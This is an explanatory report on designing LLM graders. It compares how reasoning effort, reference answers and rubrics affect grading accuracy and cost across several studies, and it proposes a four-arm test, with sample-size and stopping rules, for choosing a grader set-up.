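These models are all from 2025 or earlier. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten newer reasoning models as graders, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Given the questions and correct answers, the graders judged whether Gemini 3.1 Pro had correctly answered each of 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many fields. Each grader ran at low and medium effort with each of three prompts, for 60 set-ups in total.

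Average accuracy was 96.5% at medium effort and 96.4% at low effort. This is weaker evidence against using more reasoning effort than it looks, because the labels came largely from the graders themselves. When at least 90% of the set-ups gave the same verdict, that verdict became the label. All 60 set-ups agreed on 429 answers, so all were correct on those by definition. On another 124, at least 90% had to be correct. The average therefore could not have fallen below 90%, even if every set-up had been wrong on all the other answers.

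The remaining 47 answers, which people labelled, are more informative. Accuracy on them was 64.2% at medium effort and 64.5% at low effort, so the conclusion about effort still holds. It is narrow, though, because the sample is small and the experiment didn't include high effort or graders with thinking switched off. The graders also had the correct answer, which limited how much extra effort could help.

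When the effort changed, 13.5% of verdicts on the disputed answers switched, but about as many went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Some of these would presumably have switched between two identical runs.

The choice of model mattered far more. On the disputed answers, gpt-oss-120b was right 81.4% of the time and Gemini 3.7 Flash 33.7%. Leniency, which Vaugrante and Hagendorff define as the share of a grader's errors that are wrong acceptances, was 97.2% for Gemini and 41.1% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Gemini wrongly accepted about 208 answers and wrongly rejected 6, while GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly accepted about 65 and wrongly rejected 93. Gemini may have favoured the answers because another Gemini model wrote them.

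The prompt also changed the kind of errors the graders made. They made 406 errors with the shortest prompt and 475 with the longest, which included detailed principles and examples. Wrong acceptances fell from about 330 to about 249, while wrong rejections rose from 76 to 226. Some of these rejections may be less serious than they look, because when only a few set-ups rejected an answer, the majority's acceptance automatically became the label.

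For a training reward, too, the grader's measured accuracy is a better guide than whether it reasons, as Yan and colleagues' training experiment suggests.

### What a verdict costs

On ProfBench, GPT-5 cost about 0.2 cents per verdict at minimal effort, 0.3 cents at low effort and 0.9 cents at high effort. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost 1.2 cents, and the grader that mixed two effort settings cost 0.02 cents. These are 2025 prices, so the ratios are more useful than the amounts. Wang and colleagues compare the $0.70 total for their grader with $1,320 for the grader test in PaperBench, a benchmark for reproducing research papers, though the two tests involve very different material.

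Long inputs and repeated runs raise the price of grading. Croxford and colleagues' grader took 22 seconds to rate a summary, compared with ten minutes for a physician, and cost about 5 cents. But the correlation of 0.818 is for the median of seven runs, which would cost about 35 cents per summary.

Caching discounts for repeated input make extra thinking relatively more expensive. When a grader judges 30 criteria on the same response, the provider may charge much less for rereading the response if it comes before the criterion in the prompt, but the discount doesn't apply to the thinking. Without the discount, GPT-5 costs 2.6 times as much at high effort as at low. If the input costs a tenth as much, the ratio rises to about 4.6.

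### When extra effort pays

A simple way to decide is to divide the extra cost per verdict by the gain in the share of correct verdicts, which gives the price of one additional correct verdict. The table shows this calculation for ProfBench, using macro-F1 in place of the share of correct verdicts. This substitution is roughly fair because the experts marked about half the criteria as met.

| Change in effort | Extra cost per 1,000 verdicts | Additional correct verdicts per 1,000 | Price of each |
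|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, minimal → low | $0.05 | 122 | 0.04 cents |
| GPT-5 nano, low → high | $0.47 | 15 | 3 cents |
| gpt-oss-120b, low → high | $0.11 | 11 | 1 cent |
| GPT-5, minimal → low | $1.23 | 11 | 11 cents |
| GPT-5, low → high | $5.40 | 2 | $2.70 |
| o3, low → high | $2.00 | −8 | none gained |

Extra effort is worthwhile if this price is below the value of a correct verdict. One possible value is the cost of having an expert check the verdict instead, which is $1 if the check takes a minute and the expert charges $60 an hour. By that standard, every change in the table is worthwhile except raising GPT-5 or o3 from low to high effort.

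The estimated gain is usually the least reliable part of this calculation. If the estimate is two more correct verdicts per 1,000, the true gain could easily be zero, so it is safer to use the lower end of the confidence interval from a paired comparison that resamples whole tasks. If that end is zero or below, the sample gives no good reason to pay more.

Comparing models before raising the effort can also save money. At high effort, gpt-oss-120b came within 0.1 points of GPT-5's macro-F1 at 3% of the cost. Another option is to spend the money on adding a different model. In a separate test by Vaugrante and Hagendorff, where models rated the sentiment and toxicity of sentences, averaging three set-ups with different models reduced the average bias relative to human ratings by 35 to 37%.

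Low effort is a reasonable default for a new rubric, and minimal effort is risky with small models. One can then compare low and high effort on an expert-labelled sample, separately for each type of criterion. High effort is most likely to help on criteria like A when the grader has to do the calculation itself, and on those that require counting or checking every figure in a response. Low effort is probably enough for B.

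## Using a reference and reasoning together

If criterion B needs little reasoning because it already states the answer, a reference of $243 should make reasoning unnecessary for criterion A, "calculates the net present value correctly". A careful written calculation would give the grader the same figure, so using both seems wasteful. But if the reference is a ten-page model answer and the response is just as long, the grader may have to reason before it can compare them.

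### The 2023 test on mathematics

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports an early comparison of judge reasoning and reference answers in pairwise grading. GPT-4 compared two weak chatbots' answers to ten mathematics questions, seeing each pair in both orders. The researchers counted a failure whenever GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct. GPT-4 failed 14 times out of 20 with the ordinary prompt, 6 times when told to solve the problem first, and 3 times when given a reference answer.

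The ordinary prompt already asked for a short explanation before the verdict, so the fall from 14 to 6 comes from telling GPT-4 to solve the problem. The reference also came from GPT-4, which solved each problem without seeing the chatbots' answers. The researchers then pasted that solution into the grading prompt. Both improved prompts therefore used GPT-4's own reasoning, and they differed mainly in whether it could see the chatbots' answers while it worked.

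One problem asked for the total cost of five novels at $20, three history books at $30 and two philosophy books at $45, which is $280. GPT-4 got this right when asked separately. When it graded with the ordinary prompt, it correctly wrote $100, $90 and $90 but added them up to $295, the wrong total in one of the responses it was grading. Zheng and colleagues report that GPT-4 often copied mistakes this way even when told to solve the problem first.

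The gap between 6 failures and 3 could easily be due to chance, since there were only ten questions. The researchers also didn't try the two remedies together, so the test can't show whether combining them would reduce failures further.

### Crossing reference, criteria and reasoning

In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) had GPT-4o score responses from 1 to 5 on BIGGEN-Bench, a set of open-ended tasks, each with hand-written criteria and a reference answer. They tested GPT-4o with and without the criteria, the reference answer and written reasoning, in every combination. The table shows how well the average of five scores correlated with human scores.

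| GPT-4o sees | No reasoning | Reasoning first | Gain from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference | 0.664 | 0.666 | 0.002 |
| Criteria only | 0.641 | 0.638 | −0.003 |
| Reference only | 0.570 | 0.591 | 0.021 |
| Neither | 0.422 | 0.487 | 0.065 |

Subtracting rows gives the gain from the reference. With the criteria present, the gain was 0.023 without reasoning and 0.028 with it. With no criteria, the gain was 0.148 without reasoning and 0.104 with it.

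The interaction between two aids is the score with both, minus the scores with each one alone, plus the score with neither. Zero means that their gains add up, a negative number means that they overlap, and a positive number means that each aid makes the other more useful. Without the criteria, the interaction between the reference and the reasoning is −0.044, so their gains partly overlap. With the criteria, it is 0.005, which is effectively zero because reasoning did not improve the score.

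The criteria mattered more than either the reference or the reasoning. Adding them to a prompt that had neither raised the correlation by 0.219. They were specific to each task and described every score level, so they probably contained much of what a grader would otherwise get from a reference or work out for itself.

Describing only scores 1 and 5 gave the highest correlation of the versions tested, slightly above describing all five scores. This suits met-or-unmet criteria, which need only a clear description of what passes and what fails.

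Averaging five scores also provided some of the benefit of reasoning. When GPT-4o had only the reference, reasoning added 0.064 with a single score, produced by always choosing the most likely next word, but only 0.021 with the average of five scores. Five scores without reasoning may well cost less than one long analysis, because the grader writes so little each time.

Yamauchi and colleagues published no confidence intervals, so the differences of 0.002 and 0.003 show only that reasoning had no visible effect. They also tested Llama 3.1 70B, but only with reasoning. It gained more from the reference than GPT-4o did (0.060 with the criteria and 0.209 without them), as one would expect of a weaker grader.

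### Reasoning before seeing the response

Checking the actions of AI agents more closely resembles grading single criteria. When an agent calls a tool, for example to look up a rental car, it has to fill in values such as the vehicle's ID. In *Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), graders decided whether each value was right, so each verdict covered one requirement.

The researchers had Qwen3.8-27B read the full task history and, without seeing the agent's proposed values, write down what each value should be and where it came from. The same model then graded the proposed values with and without this reference, and with thinking on and off. It had the full history every time. The scores are AUROC in percent, which is the chance that the grader rates a randomly chosen correct value above a randomly chosen wrong one.

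| Grader's thinking | No reference | Reference | Gain from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 85.5 | 96.0 | 10.6 |
| On | 90.3 | 94.7 | 4.5 |

Thinking added 4.8 points without the reference and subtracted 1.3 points with it, and both 95% intervals exclude zero. The interaction is about −6.1 points, so the benefits of the two aids clearly overlapped.

Reasoning may have lowered AUROC slightly without making the verdicts worse. It tends to push a grader's probabilities towards 0 or 1, while AUROC rewards finely graded probabilities. The experiment doesn't show how many yes-or-no verdicts would have changed.

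Thinking still mattered when the model wrote the reference. In a related test where the grader saw a shortened history, turning thinking off while the model wrote the references lowered the grader's AUROC from 95.1 to 88.2. Thinking therefore added about 7 points before the model saw the proposed value and nothing afterwards. This fits the bookshop example, where GPT-4 added correctly until it saw somebody else's total. Thinking at the reference stage also takes less compute, since one reference serves every response to the task.

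References written by the grader worked much less well in *No Free Labels*, where they failed mostly on questions the grader couldn't answer. In the tool-call experiment, most of the values were in the history, so the model only had to find them. Model-written references still need checking, because Ma and colleagues found that replacing the right value with a wrong one could reverse the graders' verdicts.

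### An examination study without human marks

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) makes the strongest claim that a good reference removes the need for reasoning. The study used 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at low, medium and high effort, wrote the answers. Each of these six configurations then graded every answer three times.

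Raising the effort of the model that wrote an answer changed the answer's mark by up to 0.143 of full marks, while raising the grader's effort changed the average mark by at most 0.006. Higher grader effort did make Luna's marks more consistent. When Luna regraded the same answer, the typical variation fell from 0.080 at low effort to 0.038 at high effort.

Lin then removed parts of the scoring guidance for 12 of the questions. The measure is an intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in marks that comes from differences between answers rather than from the graders.

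| Graders see | Reliability | Change in average mark |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and official answer | 0.880 | n/a |
| Official answer only | 0.888 | +0.016 |
| Neither | 0.628 | +0.074 |

Both changes in the last column are relative to the full guidance. Dropping the criteria made almost no difference. Dropping the official answer as well made marks more generous and less reliable, and effort mattered more. Without the answer, Luna's marks differed from those given with full guidance by an average of 0.143 at low effort and 0.114 at high effort. This gap was about twice as large as when the graders had the official answer.

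The marks separated good answers from bad ones as well as before on a mathematics question and a civics question that graders could work out for themselves. On questions that graders could check only against the official answer, the spread of marks shrank to about a third of its earlier size. Reasoning can replace a reference only when graders can work out the answer themselves.

No human marked these answers, so 0.888 measures agreement among the graders, not accuracy. As checks, the study included blank answers, which always scored zero, and copies of the official answers, which averaged 0.990 of full marks. These checks don't show that the graders give partly correct answers the marks an examiner would.

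The fall to 0.628 partly reflects graders no longer telling answers apart. An intraclass correlation drops when graders disagree more, but also when they give every answer much the same mark, and here the marks did bunch together. Three of the 12 questions also had no official answer, so the second removal took nothing away for those.

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), a study of Thai bar-exam essays, shows that agreement between graders can differ greatly from accuracy. Agreement among three model graders (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.77 with all the guidance, 0.57 without the grading regulation and 0.47 without the model answer. Human examiners with all the guidance reached only 0.36. Even without the model answer, the models agreed with each other more than the examiners did, and this can't be because the models knew the right marks better. Removing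 the regulation also did substantial harm here, unlike removing the criteria in Lin's study.

### When a reference makes reasoning more useful

Studies with human marks show a different pattern for long answers. In *GradeLegal*, Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026) had 27 models grade German law students' essays on a scale from 0 to 18. The prompts contained either minimal instructions alone or fuller instructions with a points-based rubric, a sample solution or both. Three of the models, all from the Qwen3 family, came in versions with and without thinking. The table averages these three models' weighted kappas, which measure agreement with the expert grades and penalize large gaps more than small ones.

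| Grader sees | Criminal law, without → with thinking | Public law, without → with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.03 → 0.03 |
| Sample solution | 0.05 → 0.20 | 0.17 → 0.48 |
| Rubric | 0.03 → 0.25 | 0.26 → 0.58 |
| Both | 0.08 → 0.37 | 0.24 → 0.69 |

Thinking helped most when the grader had all the guidance and did not help when it had none. Presumably a model cannot work out how this examiner distributes the points by thinking alone. With the rubric, the grader still has to find each element in a long essay, award its points, add them up and convert the total to the 18-point scale. A model without thinking has less room for these steps.

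The rubric also helped the thinking models more than the solution did. For GPT-5, agreement in criminal law was 0.557 with the rubric and 0.392 with the solution. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, likewise concludes that a task-specific rubric does the most to bring automatic grades closer to human ones. Lin's finding that nearly all the benefit comes from the official answer is therefore not a good reason to drop the criteria.

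The evidence is also limited. It comes from 71 essays on one criminal-law case and only 16 on one public-law case. The thinking versions of Qwen3 are separately trained models, so they differ from the non-thinking versions in more than thinking. The smaller Ministral model did worse with reasoning than without it when it had both the rubric and the solution.

Whether thinking helps a grader that already has a reference solution may also depend on the model. Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, graded 570 students' programming exams, marked out of 35, with the reference solution in the prompt. Thinking cut the average error of Gemini Flash-Lite, a cheap model, from 3.34 points to 2.05. For the stronger Gemini 3 Flash, tested on the first 100 students, the error went from 1.23 to 1.39. The stronger model could evidently apply the solution without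 thinking at length.

### Why RubricEval found a large gain

Reasoning raised balanced accuracy by 7 to 8 points in *RubricEval*, where graders judged one criterion at a time without a reference. In one row of the table from Yamauchi and colleagues, GPT-4o also had criteria and no reference, but reasoning did not improve its grading. Something other than the missing reference must explain why reasoning helped in one case and not the other.

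One possible explanation is the difference in tasks. Many *RubricEval* criteria concern length, format or required content, which a grader can check step by step. A grader scoring the overall quality of a response from 1 to 5 has fewer definite steps to write down.

Correlation and balanced accuracy are also sensitive to different errors. If people score three responses 2, 3 and 4 and the grader scores them 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is perfect although every score is too high. Reasoning that removed this leniency would leave the correlation unchanged. With met-or-unmet verdicts, removing leniency turns wrong acceptances into correct rejections, which raises balanced accuracy.

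The labels differ too. People supplied the scores in BIGGEN-Bench, while the model-made labels in *RubricEval* may favour graders that reason.

The choice of cases could matter most for anyone planning a budget. *RubricEval* kept only 3,486 of its 20,685 original criteria, about 17%, all of which its four labelling models had disagreed on. If reasoning adds 8.4 points on those criteria and nothing on the rest, it adds about 1.4 points overall. The true figure is probably higher, because a weaker grader would also make mistakes on criteria that four strong models agreed on. Still, a team grading an ordinary mixture of criteria shouldn't expect a gain of 8 points.

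No experiment tests these explanations separately, so their relative importance is unknown. Together, the experiments suggest that reasoning adds little when the reference already gives the result that the reasoning would have produced, but still helps when the reference or the criterion leaves the grader with several steps to carry out.

### A starting point for each type of criterion

The table applies this rule to criteria A, B and C and to three other common types.

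| Criterion | Reference answer | Grading note | Reasoning | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: leaves out the result | Yes, a checked one | Accepted range, common wrong figures | Yes if there is no reference; otherwise test it | Low with a reference; test high without |
| B: states the result | No | How much rounding to accept | Usually unnecessary | Low |
| C: judges the quality of an explanation | No | The main risk, examples of jargon | Test it, naming the check | Low |
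| Counts or checks every item | No | What counts as an item | Yes | Test high |
| Must agree with documents | No, give the source material | Which document takes priority | Yes, quoting the passage | Low |
| Gives partial credit for a long answer | Yes, with a marking scheme | Points for each step | Yes | Test low against high |

For A, the grader can use the note written earlier instead of the full solution. The note gives $243.43, the accepted range and the likely mistakes, which is all the grader needs unless the working earns credit. The evidence is strongest for this row.

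For criterion B, "states a net present value of about $243", the only open question is whether $250 counts, and the note should settle that. Many reasoning models can't switch their thinking off completely, so low effort is the sensible setting for them.

Criterion C, "explains the main risk clearly to a non-specialist", is mostly a matter of judgment. A sample explanation could lead the grader to reject other good ones, as happened with the summaries in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*. The note can name the risk without including a full explanation to imitate. It is uncertain whether reasoning helps, so the following test is more important for C than for B.

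### The four-arm test

The test involves grading the same responses on the same criteria in four ways: with neither a reference nor reasoning, with only a reference, with only reasoning, and with both. It needs expert verdicts and should cover one type of criterion at a time. A note that contains the answer counts as a reference here.

Everything else in the prompt has to stay the same. When Habibullah and colleagues added a short preamble that called for harsh marking and forbade partial credit for code that didn't run, the average error of 14 out of 17 open models rose to 8 points or more out of 35, far more than most graders gain from a reference or reasoning. The model's hidden thinking should be off in the two arms without reasoning. If it can't be turned off, low and high effort can replace "without" and "with" reasoning.

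Before grading anything, one should choose the comparison that will decide the matter. For A, the most useful one is usually "both" against "reference only", because it shows whether reasoning is still worth paying for. The required number of verdicts is roughly

n = 7.85 × (c − g²) / g²,

where g is the smallest gain worth having and c is the share of verdicts that the change will flip in either direction. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a gain of that size at the 5% level. A pilot on a few dozen verdicts gives a rough value for c.

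Suppose a gain below 3 points isn't worth the cost and the pilot suggests that reasoning flips 5% of verdicts. The formula then gives a sample size of about 430 verdicts. With ten verdicts per task and a correlation of 0.1 between their changes, the number rises to about 810. A sample of 90 tasks, each with five responses and two A-type criteria, provides 900. At a minute per verdict, an expert needs 15 hours to label them.

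With only 100 labelled verdicts, and under the same assumptions about correlation, the test would detect a gain of about 15 points. A reference might well produce a gain that large on A, but the test would probably miss any further gain from reasoning.

The sample size also has to stay fixed. Checking the results after every batch and stopping at the first significant difference produces false alarms, about 14% of the time with five checks instead of the intended 5%. A simple rule allows one early look, after 45 of the 90 tasks. The test stops there only if the gain is at least 2.8 times its standard error, calculated by task. Otherwise it runs to the end, where the threshold is 1.98. (This is the O'Brien–Fleming rule from medical trials.)

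The decision rule should be written down too. It might be to use the reference alone if the whole 95% interval for the extra gain is below 3 points, even if it is also above zero, because a gain that small doesn't justify the added cost. Both aids would be used if the whole interval is above zero and it reaches 3 points or more. If neither condition holds, the cheaper set-up would be kept and the question treated as open.

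### An invented result

Suppose experts mark 450 of the 900 criteria as met and 450 as unmet, and the four arms give these invented results:

| Set-up | Right on met criteria | Right on unmet criteria | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 405 | 270 | 75.0% |
| Reasoning only | 396 | 351 | 83.0% |
| Reference only | 414 | 405 | 91.0% |
| Both | 405 | 418 | 91.4% |

At the early look, adding reasoning to the reference had corrected 14 verdicts and made 8 wrong. This net gain of 6 was about 0.9 standard errors, so the test continued.

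The bare grader is lenient, accepting 180 of the 450 unmet criteria. Adding the reference corrects 160 wrong verdicts but makes 16 correct ones wrong, raising accuracy by 16 points. The 95% interval for this gain, allowing for criteria that share a task, is about 12 to 20 points, so the reference is clearly worth having.

Reasoning without a reference gains 8 points (interval roughly 5 to 11). If the two gains added up, accuracy with both would be 99%, but it is 91.4%, an interaction of −7.6 points. Part of that could be a ceiling effect, since a grader that is already right 91% of the time has little room to improve. The aids also overlap on individual verdicts. Reasoning alone fixed 100, and the reference alone fixed 92 of those, evidently because both supplied the missing figure.

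In the deciding comparison, adding reasoning to the reference corrects 24 wrong verdicts and makes 20 correct ones wrong. The gain is 0.4 points, with an interval of about −1.5 to 2.4. The whole interval is below the written rule's 3-point threshold, so the grader should use the reference alone. For new tasks, it should use reasoning until a reference is available.

When reasoning is added, wrong acceptances fall from 45 to 32 and wrong rejections rise from 36 to 45. A developer who uses the verdicts as a training reward might care more about wrong acceptances and so still want the reasoning. But nobody planned this comparison, so it needs to be repeated on a fresh sample before it changes the decision.

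Suppose also that, of the 16 verdicts that the reference changed from right to wrong, 11 rejected responses that the experts accepted. If most of those responses discounted the payments from the middle of each year, the reference is too narrow and the note should also list $304. That would raise accuracy further at no extra cost per verdict.

If the reference and reasoning each helped little alone but helped a lot together, as with the law essays, the grader probably needs reasoning to apply the reference. If the reference helped on unmet criteria but caused the grader to reject many met ones, fixing the reference should come before adding reasoning.

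The result holds for one grader and one type of criterion. When the model changes, rerunning "reference only" and "both" on the same labelled verdicts is usually enough and takes no more expert time.
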